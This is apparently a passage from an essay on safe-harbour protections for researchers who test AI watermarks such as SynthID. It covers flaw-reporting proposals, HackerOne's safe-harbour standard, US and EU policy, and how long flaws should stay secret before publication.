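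In 2025, Longpre and a larger group followed this with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which called for standard reports of AI flaws, company programmes that accept such reports from anyone, and a shared system for passing them on to every company affected. Such a system is needed for watermarks, for example, because SynthID now marks content from Google, OpenAI and several other companies, so a researcher who finds a flaw in it may have to warn all of them. Each company has its own terms, so a promise of protection from Google wouldn't stop OpenAI from closing the researcher's account.

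In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to report flaws, published a standard safe-harbour promise for AI research that its customers can adopt. It covers only the systems of companies that adopt it. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been that it should not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but this doesn't stop companies from suing. Most large AI companies have accepted the EU Code's duties on testing and access, but the Code's section for providers doesn't include a promise to leave good-faith testers alone.

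Researchers who test a public watermarking method with their own keys avoid most of these risks, because they don't need an account that a company could close. This may be one reason academics have tested research watermarks much more thoroughly than commercial ones.

A safe harbour for watermark research also has to cover publication, which is where the SDMI agreement failed. Many companies protect testers only if they keep a flaw secret until it is fixed. If no update can repair the marks on pictures already released, that condition could prevent a researcher from ever publishing. A fixed period of secrecy, such as 90 days, would give the company time to improve its detector or change a key. The safe harbour could then let the researcher publish the failure rate in every case, with stricter conditions for releasing code.
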